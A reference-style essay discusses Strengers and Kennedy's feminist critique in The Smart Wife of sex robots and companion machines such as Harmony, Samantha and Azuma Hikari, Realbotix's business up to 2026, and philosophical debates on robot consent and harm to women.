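# Jenny Kennedy and Yolande Strengers on Sex Robots and Companion Machines in The Smart Wife

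## The book and its idea of the smart wife

*The Smart Wife* (2020), by Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy, is a book of feminist criticism about machines for the home. Strengers and Kennedy argue that technology companies have modelled voice assistants, household robots and sex robots on a compliant housewife, and that this model should change. They discuss sex robots mainly in the fifth of eight chapters, "Harmony", named after a talking sex robot sold by the American company RealDoll.

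Both authors are social scientists in Melbourne who study what people do with technology at home. Strengers is a professor of digital technology and society at Monash University, where she works on energy use and on equity in new technologies. She now leads a project on "cute" home helper robots that runs until 2029. Kennedy is an associate professor in media and communication at RMIT University. Her current work centres on digital inclusion, for example among low-income families and remote Indigenous communities, according to her profile at ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making. Strengers came to the subject of the book while studying the environmental impact and usefulness of networked home devices, when their female voices caught her attention, according to Monash Lens' *Help or hindrance?*, an article for which she gave an interview.

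The book is partly scholarship and partly a polemic for general readers. Linda Paxling, who reviewed it for the journal *Tecnoscienza*, found it theory-driven but full of jokes from popular culture and knowledge of the market. The theory comes largely from feminist scholars of technology such as Donna Haraway and Judy Wajcman. In *Male-Order Brides*, an excerpt they adapted for the magazine *Slate*, Strengers and Kennedy call themselves killjoys of the smart wife in her present form, but deny being hostile to men, technology or people whose sexuality includes machines. They want to redesign the smart wife, which they call a "reboot".

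### Wifework and the 1950s housewife

Kennedy and Strengers use "smart wife" to mean feminised AI, in a robot or a connected device, that does domestic, caring or intimate work traditionally expected of wives. "Smart" here means digital, internet-connected or robotic, as Paxling explains, and "wife" means the archetype of a person who takes on all the domestic responsibilities of a home. Catherine Rottenberg (2020), reviewing the book for *Times Higher Education*, rightly calls the language tongue-in-cheek.

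Kennedy and Strengers use "wifework" to mean the domestic, emotional and sexual labour traditionally expected of a wife. Susan Maushart had earlier used the word in *Wifework* (2001) for everything that wives still do to maintain their husbands, from housework to sex, in marriages where both partners profess equality. A sex robot can count as a smart wife because wifework includes sex.

Kennedy and Strengers identify the American housewife of the 1950s, and her British counterpart, as the main model for these machines. She is white, middle-class, heterosexual and nurturing, and keeps a spotless home. They trace part of her influence through science fiction, which designers of robots and AI often name as their inspiration. Rosie, the robot housekeeper in the 1960s cartoon *The Jetsons*, did the family's chores, and Strengers told Monash Lens that the smart-home industry has been pursuing a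 similar housekeeper ever since. Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer this model, because most people find a woman's voice comforting and a compliant character makes a listening device in the kitchen seem less threatening.

Demand for smart wives comes from what Kennedy and Strengers call a "wife drought". More women have taken paid work, fewer people marry or live with a partner, and fewer women are willing to define themselves through men, so the supply of unpaid wives has shrunk while the work remains. The historian of technology Rachel Maines quotes the book's figure that women still do around 75 per cent of the world's unpaid care and domestic labour.

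The housewife image fits Rosie better than it fits Harmony, because the sitcom wife of the 1950s was cheerful and obliging but not pornographic. Kennedy and Strengers recognise this difficulty, and in the *Slate* excerpt they describe the industry's ideal as a nostalgic and "sometimes porn-inspired" wifely figure. Paxling reports that they also find a different type, a young, timid and sexualised woman or girl, in assistants from China, India, Japan and South Korea. All these types are compliant, and the argument about sex robots depends much more on compliance than on domesticity.

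### One category for a speaker, a vacuum cleaner and a sex robot

Rottenberg writes that the category ranges from Amazon's voice assistant Alexa to the robot vacuum cleaner Roomba to Roxxxy, a sex robot from the American firm TrueCompanion. Strengers and Kennedy group these machines, which have almost no hardware in common, by the job they do and who used to do it. A vacuum cleaner and a sex robot both belong because each takes over part of a wife's work.

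There is also a technical case for the grouping. Strengers told Monash Lens that sex robots share the "servile personalities" of voice assistants and run on fairly similar voice software. Three years before the book, the philosopher John Danaher (2017) reported in *Should We Be Thinking About Sex Robots?* that RealDoll planned a cloud-based AI personality similar to Apple's Siri and Microsoft's Cortana. Masterson and Robert later examined 86 publicity interviews and press releases from Realbotix, a company that made sex dolls before robots. In *Rebranding Sex Robots*, they found that the company presented its robots in terms of their social intelligence. The distinction between a sex robot and a companion machine (a robot, hologram or chatbot designed to offer company or affection, with or without sex) now depends as much on marketing as on engineering.

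Grouped with Alexa, sex robots look like an extreme case of a design habit that has reached tens of millions of homes, rather than an oddity that a few men buy. In *Rethinking ‘Sex Robots’*, Chloé Locatelli (2022) makes the related complaint that academic work fixates on a hypothetical sex robot and neglects the apps, avatars and virtual characters that already trade on femininity.

The category also hides large differences between the devices in it. A Roomba has no voice and barely a body, and is feminine mostly because of the names owners give it, whereas Harmony has a sculpted female body and exists for sex. Evidence about one end of this range therefore doesn't apply to the other without further argument. For example, the fact that people swear at a speaker when it mishears them is weak evidence about what a man learns from a sex doll. Maines questions the category's boundary. She found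 no comparison in the book with the industrial robots that have built cars for decades, and she asks whether one can exploit a robot that produces an orgasm but not one that produces a car. Kennedy and Strengers could answer that their objection doesn't apply to welding arms because nobody builds them to resemble women. That answer works for Harmony and Alexa, but less well for the Roomba, which is in the category mainly because of the chore it does.

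### What counts as a sex robot

"Smart wife" is too loose a term to settle which products are sex robots. For that, scholars often cite Danaher's definition. A sex robot, on his account, is an artificial entity that people use for sexual stimulation and release and that meets three conditions:

- It has a humanoid form, meaning that its makers intend it to represent a human or humanlike being in appearance, and people take it that way.
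- It moves or behaves in a humanlike way, again in both intention and reception.
- It has some degree of artificial intelligence, so that it can interpret and respond to information around it. Simple preprogrammed responses are enough.

Döring (2021), in *Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*, defines sex dolls as humanlike, anatomically correct dolls used for arousal and pleasure, alone or with a partner. A plain doll therefore has the required form and use, but it does not qualify because it does not move, behave or respond to anything.

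A doll with a talking head is harder to classify. RealDoll's prototype, as Danaher described it in 2017, had a moving head and face and could converse through an AI personality, but the company had no plans for moving limbs. It meets the requirements for form and intelligence, but whether its behavior is humanlike depends on how strict the standard is. Danaher listed the prototype and Roxxxy as the two sex robots he knew of, even though he judged Roxxxy's movements too limited to be humanlike. Roxxxy could swivel its head and gyrate but not walk unaided or move its limbs. Locatelli was stricter and wrote in 2022 that nobody could yet buy a fully developed sex robot. By a strict standard, Harmony is an expensive doll with a conversational head. This reference follows the more lenient standard and counts Harmony as a sex robot, as Strengers and Kennedy do when they call it a sexbot.

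Whether a chatbot counts as a sex robot depends on its appearance and use. Danaher leaves open whether a sex robot needs a physical body, and says that a virtual being could qualify. Locatelli reads the definition as covering holograms, avatars and chatbots if they have a humanoid form, humanlike behaviour and some intelligence. On that reading, a chatbot with an animated female avatar would be a sex robot if its user turned to it for sexual release. A text-only bot would not qualify, however explicit the conversation, because it has no humanoid form. Since the definition includes use, the same app could be a sex robot for one subscriber and a nonsexual companion machine for another.

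The categories of smart wife and sex robot overlap, but neither contains the other. Alexa, for example, is a smart wife but not a sex robot. TrueCompanion also advertised a male version of Roxxxy, called Rocky. Danaher could find no pictures of Rocky, but if it exists, it is a sex robot and hardly a wife.

### The evidence, and where "Harmony" stands

Paxling lists Strengers and Kennedy's own research as interviews, observation and home tours in Australian households, interviews with Australian industry insiders, and content analysis of media articles and promotional videos about the smart home. That list matches a study that Strengers, Kennedy and colleagues (2018) reported for the chipmaker Intel in *The 3Ps*. They visited 31 households and interviewed 42 people there, spoke to 14 industry professionals, and analysed more than 200 articles and marketing materials. During each visit, which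 took between one and two and a half hours, residents showed the researchers around and talked about their devices.

The sample leaned towards men (25 of the 42), high earners and technology enthusiasts. Most were heterosexual couples, and 23 of the households had children. Strengers, Kennedy and colleagues warn in a later paper on the same homes, *Protection, Productivity and Pleasure in the Smart Home* (2019), that the findings do not generalise.

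None of this fieldwork bears directly on sex robots. The 2018 report lists the devices in every household: nine had a robot vacuum cleaner, eight had a Google or Amazon voice assistant, and one had a connected beer fridge. It lists no sex robots or sex dolls. This is poor evidence that nobody owned one, because the researchers did not make a full audit, and not many people would show one on a group tour, which children sometimes joined. But since the fieldwork recorded no sex robot owners, the book's account of them has to come from other sources.

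For "Harmony" they draw instead on the products, the industry's promotion of them, popular culture and other scholars' arguments. Locatelli works in much the same way, reasoning that websites and advertising are the main guide to what new products claim to offer. This is reasonable evidence for claims about design, but it cannot show how buyers use the robots or are changed by owning them. Maines complains that the book contains much speculation about what might happen and little on how to measure what has happened, and her complaint applies most strongly to "Harmony". The book has no scene of a sex robot in a real home, as it does for voice assistants. During Strengers's interviews, an assistant would sometimes interrupt, and the residents would apologise for "her" as glitchy or not very bright.

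The order of the chapters helps make the book's argument persuasive. Four consecutive chapters are named after machines: Rosie, the humanoid social robot Pepper, Alexa and Harmony. By the time "Harmony" begins on page 109, the reader has met the obliging housewife cleaning, keeping company and managing the household, so her appearance in the bedroom looks like the next step. "Harmony" is the longest chapter in the book, at 36 pages. In Paxling's summary, Kennedy and Strengers find that the current market in sex robots does not support gender equality or diversity, but see advantages if designers build in affirmative consent, the standard that sex requires an active and continuing yes. The chapters that follow deal with the mockery of faulty feminine devices and with technology as a male pastime, and the last sets out the reboot.

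### Who builds these machines and who buys them

Kennedy and Strengers give figures on the technology's makers in the *Slate* excerpt, dating from 2020 or a few years earlier. Men held over 75 per cent of computer programming jobs in the United States in 2017. They filled between 77 and 83 per cent of technical positions at Apple, Facebook, Microsoft, Google and General Electric, and just over 63 per cent at Amazon. Men made up 85 per cent of AI research staff at Facebook, 90 per cent at Google, and more than 80 per cent of AI professors. Women's share of American computer science degrees fell from 37 per cent in the early 1980s to 18 per cent in 2016.

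Strengers and Kennedy infer that a mostly male workforce builds mostly male ideas of home, wives and sex into its products. The inference is plausible, but the percentages alone are not enough to establish it. Amazon had clearly the lowest male share of the companies listed, yet Alexa, like its rivals, had a female default voice in most markets. The figures also describe large technology firms and universities, not the sex robot trade, which at the time consisted of a few small companies. Its founders included Matt McMullen, who started the company behind RealDoll in 1995, and Douglas Hines, who invented Roxxxy. According to Paxling, Strengers and Kennedy observe that Harmony's creators, like those of the other assistants, are white, heterosexual American men.

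The buyers differ much more from product to product. Men make up a slight majority of buyers of smart-home devices in general. *One reason people install smart home tech is to show off*, a 2018 article in The Conversation on the authors' household research, put their share of American buyers at 57 per cent. Strengers and Kennedy add that American women aged 18 to 35 were especially keen on smart-home technology, and that women stand to gain most from care robots because they live longer and so more often develop dementia. They say that the vast majority of people interested in or buying sex robots or dolls are men, and attribute women's lack of enthusiasm to products designed around penetration. The excerpt gives no figure for this, but Danaher cites McMullen's account of a doll customer base that was less than 10 per cent female.

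More than 66 million American adults owned a smart speaker when the book came out, while Monash Lens describes sex robots as a niche market. Strengers said there that most men who acquire a sex robot want some form of relationship with a woman and have not managed to have one with a real woman, so conversation and company matter to them as well as sex. The home visits could not have tested this claim about the men's motives.

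## How Harmony and other companions are designed as women

Harmony is a talking robotic head that fits onto a sex doll. The owner controls it through a phone app. Its makers at Realbotix, Coursey, Pirzchalski, McMullen and colleagues, describe the system in some detail in *Living with Harmony*, a chapter in Zhou and Fischer's collection *AI Love You* (2019). Realbotix was then a joint venture of Abyss Creations, which made the RealDoll bodies; Daxtron Labs, which built the head's hardware and electronics; and NextOS, which supplied the conversational software.

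### The app, the head and the memory

The owner first creates a character in the app by choosing an on-screen avatar's appearance and personality. The same character then appears on the phone, in a virtual reality headset or in the robotic head. When the owner speaks, the app converts the speech to text, and a conversation engine produces a reply based partly on the chosen personality. Text-to-speech software turns the reply into audio and a sequence of phonemes, the units of sound in speech, which the app uses to move the avatar's lips. If the owner has bought a head, another program translates the avatar's movements into commands for the motors behind the face, so the head moves as the avatar does.

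Harmony can make ten separate movements. Two steer the eyes, two work the eyelids, one moves the inner eyebrows, two pull the corners of the mouth, one opens the jaw, and two turn and tilt the neck. The body below the neck can't move by itself and holds whatever pose the owner gives it. The face attaches with magnets, so an owner can swap it, and Coursey and colleagues note that the same mechanism could serve various genders and even fictional species. The version they described could not see. In demonstrations it ran through idle movements, adapted from the techniques used to animate background characters in video games, and casual observers sometimes thought it was making eye contact with them.

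Harmony's conversation system differs from Siri or Alexa mainly in its purpose. Coursey and colleagues argue that ordinary assistants cannot form close bonds with users because their makers restrict the topics they will discuss. Harmony's software covers sexual and personal topics, and it unlocks more mature conversation as its measure of "affinity" towards the user builds up over short- and long-term interaction.

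One tester, who had a master's degree in nursing automation, wrote that chatbots of the time had "goldfish memory" and could not follow the thread of a conversation, and that Harmony shared both faults. The same tester reported telling the character "I love you" and meaning it. Strengers and Kennedy mention Harmony's memory for favourite foods, which is compatible with the tester's criticism because a program can store a fact about its user and still lose track of a conversation.

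By late 2018 several thousand people had registered for the app, while customers had preordered only about 50 heads. The makers' only evidence of how people responded is a set of app testimonials that the company solicited and selected. Nearly all are glowing, and one appears twice under different user numbers. They are much better evidence of what the company was proud of than of how a typical user fared.

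### The objection to the design

In their excerpt for *Slate*, Strengers and Kennedy write that Harmony has 18 selectable personality traits, including jealous, shy, moody and insecure. It remembers its user's favourite food, as they joke any good smart wife should. It also has a removable, dishwasher-safe vagina, 42 nipple options and a choice of voices, including a "saucy Scottish accent".

Set out in steps, their objection runs roughly as follows:

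1. Harmony's design presents a woman as adjustable, devoted to a man and always available to him.
2. This picture of a woman comes from pornography and from the housewife ideal.
3. Such depictions uphold stereotypes that can damage people of all genders.
4. Designers should therefore stop building machines on this model.

The makers' chapter supports the first premise well. One tester valued Harmony for always being in a good mood and never wanting to turn anyone away. The tester who complained about its memory described the avatar as a woman "literally created to be everything I've ever desired", and concluded that a partner need not be an equal who offers a challenge. Coursey and colleagues also reproduce a poll in which the robotics researchers Matthias Scheutz and Thomas Arnold asked 100 Americans what they expected of a sex robot. Sixty-nine per cent expected it to obey orders, 27 per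 cent to take the initiative, and 11 per cent to have feelings. The makers write that they ultimately want Harmony to meet every expectation on the list in some way, so obedience was an explicit goal, though so was initiative.

The jealous and moody settings fit awkwardly with the premise of a perfectly compliant wife, who would not sulk. But the owner decides whether Harmony is moody and can change the setting when it becomes tiresome. The affinity system is a somewhat better counterexample because it withholds something from new users. They get it by using the product more, though, so the system resembles a locked level in a game more than a person with reservations.

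The evidence for the second premise is much stronger for pornography than for the housewife. DeFalco (2023), in *What Do Sex Robots Want?*, describes the open mouths, heavy-lidded eyes, splayed legs and permanently erect nipples of Harmony and Roxxxy as the standard imagery of pornography. The domestic evidence consists only of the favourite food and dishwasher examples, and the dishwasher example is really a joke about cleaning.

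The third premise could mean that the depiction is demeaning in itself, as a sexist poster is demeaning whether or not it changes anyone's behaviour. It could also mean that people who use or see these machines come to treat women worse, which is the carry-over claim and needs evidence about people. Kennedy and Strengers assert both, writing that smart wives position women as "useful and efficient commodities" and that the way people treat devices is reflected in how they treat women. On the first reading, the argument still holds even if the second is false, but it is then harder to say how much a few thousand expensive dolls matter beside the vast supply of ordinary pornography. Their best answer is probably that Harmony shares its character with Alexa, which is in far more homes.

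Strengers and Kennedy object to Harmony because it embodies a pornographic idea of female sexiness which, in some cases, celebrates nonconsensual sex. They write that they have no wish to vilify anyone's kinks, and that being a robot is not what makes Harmony creepy. Their argument therefore gives no reason to condemn a man for having sex with a machine, and it would not apply to a sex robot that did not embody this idea.

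### Azuma Hikari: sex or servitude?

Azuma Hikari has no sexual function, so she is a useful test of which part of a companion machine's design the objection applies to. She is a small anime hologram, supposedly 20 years old, who lives in a glass tube about 30 centimetres high. The Japanese company Vinclu developed her for its Gatebox device, which went into mass production in 2019, and describes her as a "bride character". She greets her "master" when he comes home, messages him during the day asking him to come back early, switches off the lights after he leaves and remembers their anniversary.

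Kennedy and Strengers call Hikari an ideal smart wife and an eerie example of feminised technology. They object to Hikari even though nobody can have sex with it, so sex cannot be essential to their complaint. They seem to object mainly to servitude, with sex as one of the services. They have a further objection to Harmony, about pornography and consent, that mostly doesn't apply to Hikari.

Hikari is an imperfect test case because her designers did sexualise her. She wears a short skirt and over-the-knee socks, and has a high voice and a coquettish giggle. Someone who thought that sex was the real problem could say that she is a sex object, even though users can't have sex with her. But Strengers and Kennedy mostly describe her attentiveness and housekeeping, so most of their criticism would still apply if Vinclu made her less sexualised.

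In the promotional video, which Locatelli analyses, a male office worker smiles at Hikari, chats with her and shows positive emotion towards nobody else all day. In the last scene he remarks how good it feels to know that someone is home. He appears to want somebody who is pleased to see him, and the video suggests that this is what the buyer is paying for. This is sadder than a master enjoying his servant, and servitude may be too simple a word for it. Strengers and Kennedy could reply that the advertisement still gives that role to a cheerful young woman with no life of her own.

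### The products that people could already buy

Hikari also matters because people could buy her. The academic fixation Locatelli complains of was on one product, the RealDoll with a robotic head, and on what future versions of it might do. The preorder figures from Harmony's makers support the complaint, since thousands of people used the app for every few dozen who wanted a head.

When Locatelli examined the website for that app, by then called RealdollX, the public pages most often described the product as a "companion" and never used the word "sex" about it. The site promised an end to loneliness and told users that the more they talked to the avatar, the more she would learn and fall in love with them. Explicit material was behind an age-restricted link, the "Private Room", and even there the text focused on shared experience. The app offered only female characters, although the makers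 had said that their mechanical head could take a face of any gender.

VirtualMate, Locatelli's third case after Hikari and RealdollX, is more openly sexual. It is a video game with an optional virtual reality headset and a motion-sensing penis sleeve that connects to the game by Bluetooth. The designers created its one character, Sheila, by combining images of women they considered desirable. In the advertising, she introduces herself as a virtual girlfriend, declares her love, and tells viewers, "Whatever you want of me, I will give you".

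Locatelli concludes that these companies are selling emotional responsiveness as much as sex, and accepts that some of Sheila's lines repeat stereotypes of sexual servitude. This largely supports Strengers and Kennedy, whom Locatelli cites with approval. It also shifts the emphasis of their argument, because if the product is affection, the 42 nipple options are a distraction and the feature that deserves scrutiny is the software that tells a lonely person it is falling in love. However, Locatelli did not study whether users feel loved.

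### DeFalco: more than an imitation of a woman

DeFalco agrees with much of the criticism so far. She finds sex robots remarkably conventional, although journalists tend to treat them as perverse and disruptive. The robots' makers reproduce a narrow, mostly white, young and able-bodied idea of the desirable woman, and design the machine to have no wishes except the user's, "demanding nothing and accepting everything".

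DeFalco disagrees with critics who ask only whether Harmony is a good or bad picture of a woman, because they treat it as nothing more than a representation. DeFalco wants to treat it as "vital matter" too, meaning a physical thing with its own properties and effects on people, some of which its designers never planned. This doesn't mean that Harmony has desires in the ordinary sense. DeFalco argues that designers work hard to hide everything strange about the machine so that it will pass as a woman, and that critics who discuss only the imitation overlook the same things.

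DeFalco borrows the term "queer use" from the feminist theorist Sara Ahmed for uses that a designer did not intend, such as birds nesting in a letterbox. The essay's examples are artworks and fiction, including the film *Ex Machina*, in which a female robot turns on the men who control her. DeFalco admits that these works largely restore the hierarchies they disturb, and fictional robots are weak evidence about real ones. A real case in the makers' chapter fits the idea better, because Harmony's pornographic design does not explain the effect. A carer for an autistic patient told Coursey and colleagues that Harmony's voice had calmed the patient during a crisis in under ten minutes, which no member of the care team had managed.

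Strengers and Kennedy could accept most of this, because a companion machine can have surprising uses and still depict women in a demeaning way. But their complaint suggests that designers should depict women better, while DeFalco's approach raises the question of why a machine for sex or company should imitate a woman at all.

### Realbotix's turn to companionship

In 2024 Tokens.com, a Canadian cryptocurrency company, bought RealDoll's parent company for $16.7 million in stock, according to Futurism's *Hard Shell Robot Taco*. The merged company became Realbotix, and its chief executive, Andrew Kiguel, replaced McMullen as its public face. The company's flagship is Aria, a full-size female robot that can move its face and arms but cannot stand or walk unaided. Futurism quotes a statement that Aria has a hard shell and no genitalia, and "is not meant for sex".

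Masterson and Robert studied how the company explained this change. They used 86 texts from 2024 and 2025: 37 press releases and articles, 36 videos totaling about 300 minutes, and 13 web pages. They coded the transcripts line by line and grouped the results by theme. The company stressed Aria's social intelligence and named museums, theme parks, hospitals and nursing homes as customers, which is plausible at a price of $175,000. Yet Kiguel also spoke of the robots as possible boyfriends or girlfriends, and presented his willingness to handle adult content as an advantage over other AI companies. When an interviewer pressed him on the link with sex dolls, he said that America has a loneliness epidemic and that the doll business provides a service to society.

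Masterson and Robert attribute the new language partly to the need to raise money. Thirteen of the 36 videos came from channels for investors, one of which disclosed a payment of $10,000 from Realbotix and a publicity firm. The videos and articles mentioned Tesla or Elon Musk 22 times. They are good evidence of how the company wanted to look, but they can't show whether the robots changed as much as the publicity did. Masterson and Robert do point out that Aria still has the sex robot's removable face, which lets one machine play several characters.

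### What the company sells in 2026

Realbotix has since tried to separate its two businesses. Brownell (2026), in *Toronto's Realbotix is splitting its adult and family-friendly robot businesses*, reported a deal in February under which Realbotix would sell its humanoid robot subsidiary to Onconetix, a listed biotech company, but keep majority control of the combined firm. By July, Realbotix said it planned to have two separately listed companies. Realbotix LLC would make robots for healthcare, education and other nonadult uses, while Intima LLC would sell adult products and own 86 per cent of RealDoll. Realbotix issued the statement during a row over "Sally", a robot ordered by a school district in upstate New York. The company denied that Sally was a repurposed sex doll (Fortune, 2026).

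The critique fits sex robots almost as well as it did in 2020. In *RealDoll's New AI Sex Robots Have Memory and Boundaries* (Fullerton, 2026), RealDoll's president, Sue Ennis, said that 12 owners were testing a new generation of sex robots, which will probably cost between $21,000 and $24,000. They are still dolls with heads that talk, blink and turn. The main advance is that the character now keeps its memory when the owner moves between the robot and the app. Owners will also be able to import a chatbot companion they already have. Some models will give spoken lessons about consent, which is new. Like Strengers and Kennedy, Ennis complained that heterosexual men decide what the industry builds and for whom.

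RealDoll now offers a new range of male dolls, starting with the $6,999 Logan, but Fullerton reported in *RealDoll's Logan* (2026) that they have no AI and do not talk. A silent male doll is, if anything, more of an object than Harmony, but it lacks the devoted personality that made Harmony a wife.

Realbotix's nonadult robots are harder to judge. In November the company opened preorders for four armless tabletop robots named Aria, Mila, Dave and Amar, at prices from just under $12,000 (Thompson, *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000*, 2026). Conversation requires a subscription, and the company presents the robots as an answer to loneliness (MATR, *US-Made Tabletop Humanoid Robots Now Available for Pre-Order for under $12,000*, 2026). Koetsier (*Robots*, 2026) describes the company's aim as making friends instead of servants.

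The argument from pornography barely applies to an armless torso. The argument from servitude still applies to some extent, since wifework includes emotional labour and a companion sold by subscription is always available. Digital Journal's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) quotes a blunter promise of devotion from one Chinese maker, which advertises a companion that "will never betray you" and will love its owner unconditionally. But two of Realbotix's four tabletop models have men's names, and if the company sells Dave on the same terms as Aria, the remaining complaint is less about how designers depict women than about buying devotion from anyone. The robots ship in 2027, and sales of each model would help show how much buyers still prefer the female models.

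## Consent and the treatment of robots

In September 2017, visitors to the Ars Electronica festival in Linz, Austria, damaged a sex robot called Samantha. Newspapers reported a sexual assault by a group of men, and several writers have since used the case to argue about consent.

### What happened to Samantha

Sergi Santos, an engineer in Barcelona, designed Samantha, a talking doll with 11 touch sensors, and sold it for £3,500. Vitzthum, in *Sex-Dolls and War-Machines*, describes how visitors at a festival had to prove that they were over 18 and pass two guards to reach a dimly lit room, where Samantha sat on a pink couch and a third guard kept watch. They could touch the doll freely, and it responded with an agreeable noise. By the end of the festival, it had broken fingers and dented breasts.

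The rest of the story is less well supported. In *A.I. Sex Robot ‘Soiled’ by ‘Barbarians’ at Austrian Tech Show*, Brown quotes Santos telling the *Daily Star* that people had "mounted" Samantha's breasts, legs and arms and left it "heavily soiled". The only evidence for the soiling is Santos's word, and he had a product to publicise. Vitzthum writes that a BBC article somewhat exaggerated the damage and prompted many stories about rogue groups of men. A mass assault seems unlikely with a guard in the room, and many people handling a soft doll carelessly could easily have caused the dents and broken fingers.

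Ars Electronica's festival page also invited visitors to touch Samantha, saying that the robot liked it and that touching its lips, breasts and vagina would move it from "family" mode towards sex. A user makes this robot willing by groping it, whereas affirmative consent requires the willingness to come first. Months before the festival, in ISPR's *Meet the AI robot who can switch between ‘family’ and ‘sexy’* (2017), the sex-tech entrepreneur Cindy Gallop objected that "a robot cannot consent" and called Samantha's built-in version of consent a dangerous model for dealing with real women.

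By October 2017 Santos had sold fewer than 100 dolls, but he had just made a deal with a Chinese manufacturer to produce 50 a week. The following year the *Daily Mirror* reported that he had given Samantha a "dummy mode", in which it stopped responding to aggressive users. Gizmodo repeated the story and then withdrew it. According to Gizmodo's *Editor's Note*, Santos denied that the mode existed, and none of the three other people Gizmodo contacted from the launch event could remember it. The *Mirror*'s reporter stood by his work, but Samantha probably never had a mode that let it refuse sex.

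According to Paxling, Kennedy and Strengers argue in "Harmony" that robotic rape and violence towards sexbots can do women further harm. The Linz case doesn't show whether they are right, because nobody knows how those visitors treat women.

### The argument from consent

From the accounts that Paxling and Maines give, Strengers and Kennedy's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A sex robot has no way of consenting to what its user asks or orders it to do, or of refusing.
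2. Its user therefore gets used to having sex without asking.
3. Users carry this habit over to women.
4. Designers should therefore build affirmative consent into the robot.

The legal writer Sinziana Gutiu has made the second step more explicit. Danaher (2017), in *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate*, treats Gutiu's version of the consent argument as the most extensive. Gutiu calls the sex robot an "ever-consenting" partner and argues that it removes any need for communication, respect or compromise, and so teaches men that "only no means no". It's odd that Gutiu's robot always consents while Gallop's never can. This disagreement matters a great deal for the remedy but makes little difference to the second step, since on both descriptions the user has no reason to ask.

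Critics of sex robots often combine three separate complaints: that the user wrongs the robot, that the act expresses contempt for women, and that it leads to real women being harmed. Each needs its own support. Norris (2017), in *The damage to Samantha the sex robot shows male aggression being normalised*, calls the Linz incident an "attack", reads it as a fantasy of male domination, and says that such robots make male violence seem acceptable. Suk Gersen (2019), in *Sex Lex Machina*, argues that how the act is described matters in law too, because the scope for regulating sex with robots depends on whether one sees it as masturbation, an intimate relationship or nonconsensual sexual contact.

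### Can a user wrong a robot?

It is probably impossible to rape any robot that companies can build today. In *Robots, rape, and representation*, the philosopher Sparrow (2017) points out that a robot that feels nothing has no interests for its user to violate, and that sex with it is strictly speaking masturbation. Sparrow doubts that the wrong would be the same even if robots became sentient. Rape harms people in a particular way because of the place sex has in human lives, and a robot that neither reproduces nor bonds sexually might care no more about sex than about theft.

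The Conversation's *Samantha's suffering* starts from the Linz incident and argues that sex machines should have rights too. *Is Sex With Robots Rape?*, an essay in the *Journal of Practical Ethics*, treats as a puzzle the common view that a lack of consent rules out sex with a person or an animal but not with a robot, and rejects three possible explanations for the difference. Robots' lack of sentience still seems a good enough explanation to act on for now. Strengers and Kennedy's argument doesn't depend on the robot being a victim, because the people they worry about are women.

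Frank and Nyholm (2017), in *Robot sex and consent*, ask whether robot consent is conceivable, possible and desirable, and give reasons for answering yes and no to each question. The answers depend partly on whether consent requires free will and consciousness. One reason to want robot consent is that consensual sex between a person and a robot might set a good example for sex between people.

The book's remedy doesn't require robots that can really consent. Danaher distinguishes consent as an attitude, which is actually being willing, from consent as a performance, which is signaling that willingness. A robot without an inner life can't have the attitude, but it can give the performance, which is enough to teach a user to wait for a yes. Real robot consent would also create a new problem, because the manufacturer would have designed the robot's wishes and then sold the robot to the person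 it was supposed to choose.

### Contempt for women

Sparrow's main argument is about what sex with a robot represents. Suppose a robot built to look like a woman says no, backs away, then struggles and shouts that the user is raping it. Since nobody can literally rape a machine, the scene can only refer to the rape of a woman. Sparrow compares the scene to an advertisement, which endorses a product even if nobody buys it.

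Sparrow argues that the meaning of an act is social, like the meaning of a word. Even if some people want a robot because it is a robot, and aren't thinking of women at all, he thinks their private reasons don't change what most other people would take the act to mean, at least while such fetishists are a small minority.

The expressive argument is fairly convincing for a robot that screams, but less so for one that says nothing. If sex without consent is rape, then sex with a silent doll represents rape too. But Sparrow suspects that most people in Australia, North America and Britain wouldn't see it that way, because they don't infer a refusal from silence in other depictions of sex. He also notes that nobody accuses the owner of a dildo of raping it. So the argument is strongest against robots that scream, which hardly exist. It is weaker against Harmony, and weaker still against visitors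 who squeezed an exhibit after the organisers had told them to.

Many people also think fantasy should be exempt from moral criticism. Sparrow partly sympathises, since novels and films would be impossible if every thought in them counted as a commitment, but he replies that people do criticise others for enjoying racist representations. He then turns to virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they reveal. On this view, a man who regularly enjoys simulating rape shows himself to be cruel and sexist even if he never touches a woman. Sparrow admits a puzzling asymmetry, because being kind to a robot dog doesn't seem to make anyone a kind person.

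On this argument, designers are more at fault than users. A user may act on impulse, but building a robot for simulated rape takes a team, funding and a long period of deliberate work, so it expresses the attitude much more fully. This conclusion fits with the work of Strengers and Kennedy, who mostly criticize the people who make smart wives.

Danaher accepts that many sex robots will carry a bad message about consent, but thinks that the message could change, because designers can alter a robot's appearance and behavior and societies can alter what a practice means. Among the Merina of Madagascar, for example, a husband is expected to pay his wife after sex as a sign of respect, whereas many Western philosophers think that such payment would corrupt a marriage. Danaher concludes that we have to judge the matter by its consequences. That seems too quick, because an insult isn't acceptable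 merely because it does no further damage. But the consequences surely matter more when we are deciding what companies may sell.

### Harm to women

Sparrow finds the third step of the argument, the carry-over claim, persuasive for two reasons. First, repeatedly pairing simulated rape with sexual pleasure looks a lot like conditioning, and companies spend billions on advertising because linking a product with pleasure seems to change what people do. Second, it would be enough for robots to affect a few users, since even a small increase in risk means that more women are raped.

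Sparrow nevertheless thinks this argument will fail to convince many people. Researchers have argued for decades over whether violent films, video games and pornography make people violent. Some people predict instead that robots would give dangerous men a harmless outlet. Another worry is that the argument proves too much. If acting out rape on a robot causes rape, then shooting humanoid robots, as police forces may come to do in target practice, should presumably cause murder.

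In *A rape-able sex robot makes the world more dangerous for women*, Norris (2017) firmly opposes such robots, but she has limited evidence. She cites a 2000 paper which found that, among people already at high risk of sexual aggression, levels of aggression were four times higher in frequent consumers of pornography, though aggressive people may simply seek out more pornography. Norris acknowledges that no research has proved a causal link between violent pornography and violence against women, and that there is no good evidence for the outlet theory either.

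Danaher draws a sceptical conclusion from the same literature. Thousands of studies have left researchers disagreeing about pornography, and nearly all of them complain about the quality of the evidence. A robot that responds to touch may well affect its user more strongly than a film, but nobody can say in advance whether it would embolden or calm him. Danaher therefore wants to treat sex robots as a social experiment, modelled on medical trials. Manufacturers would study a small group of early users before selling more widely, monitor the effects, and stop if they found serious harm. Participants in medical trials can withdraw, but Danaher concedes that it's unclear how the women who might suffer the side effects could withdraw from this experiment.

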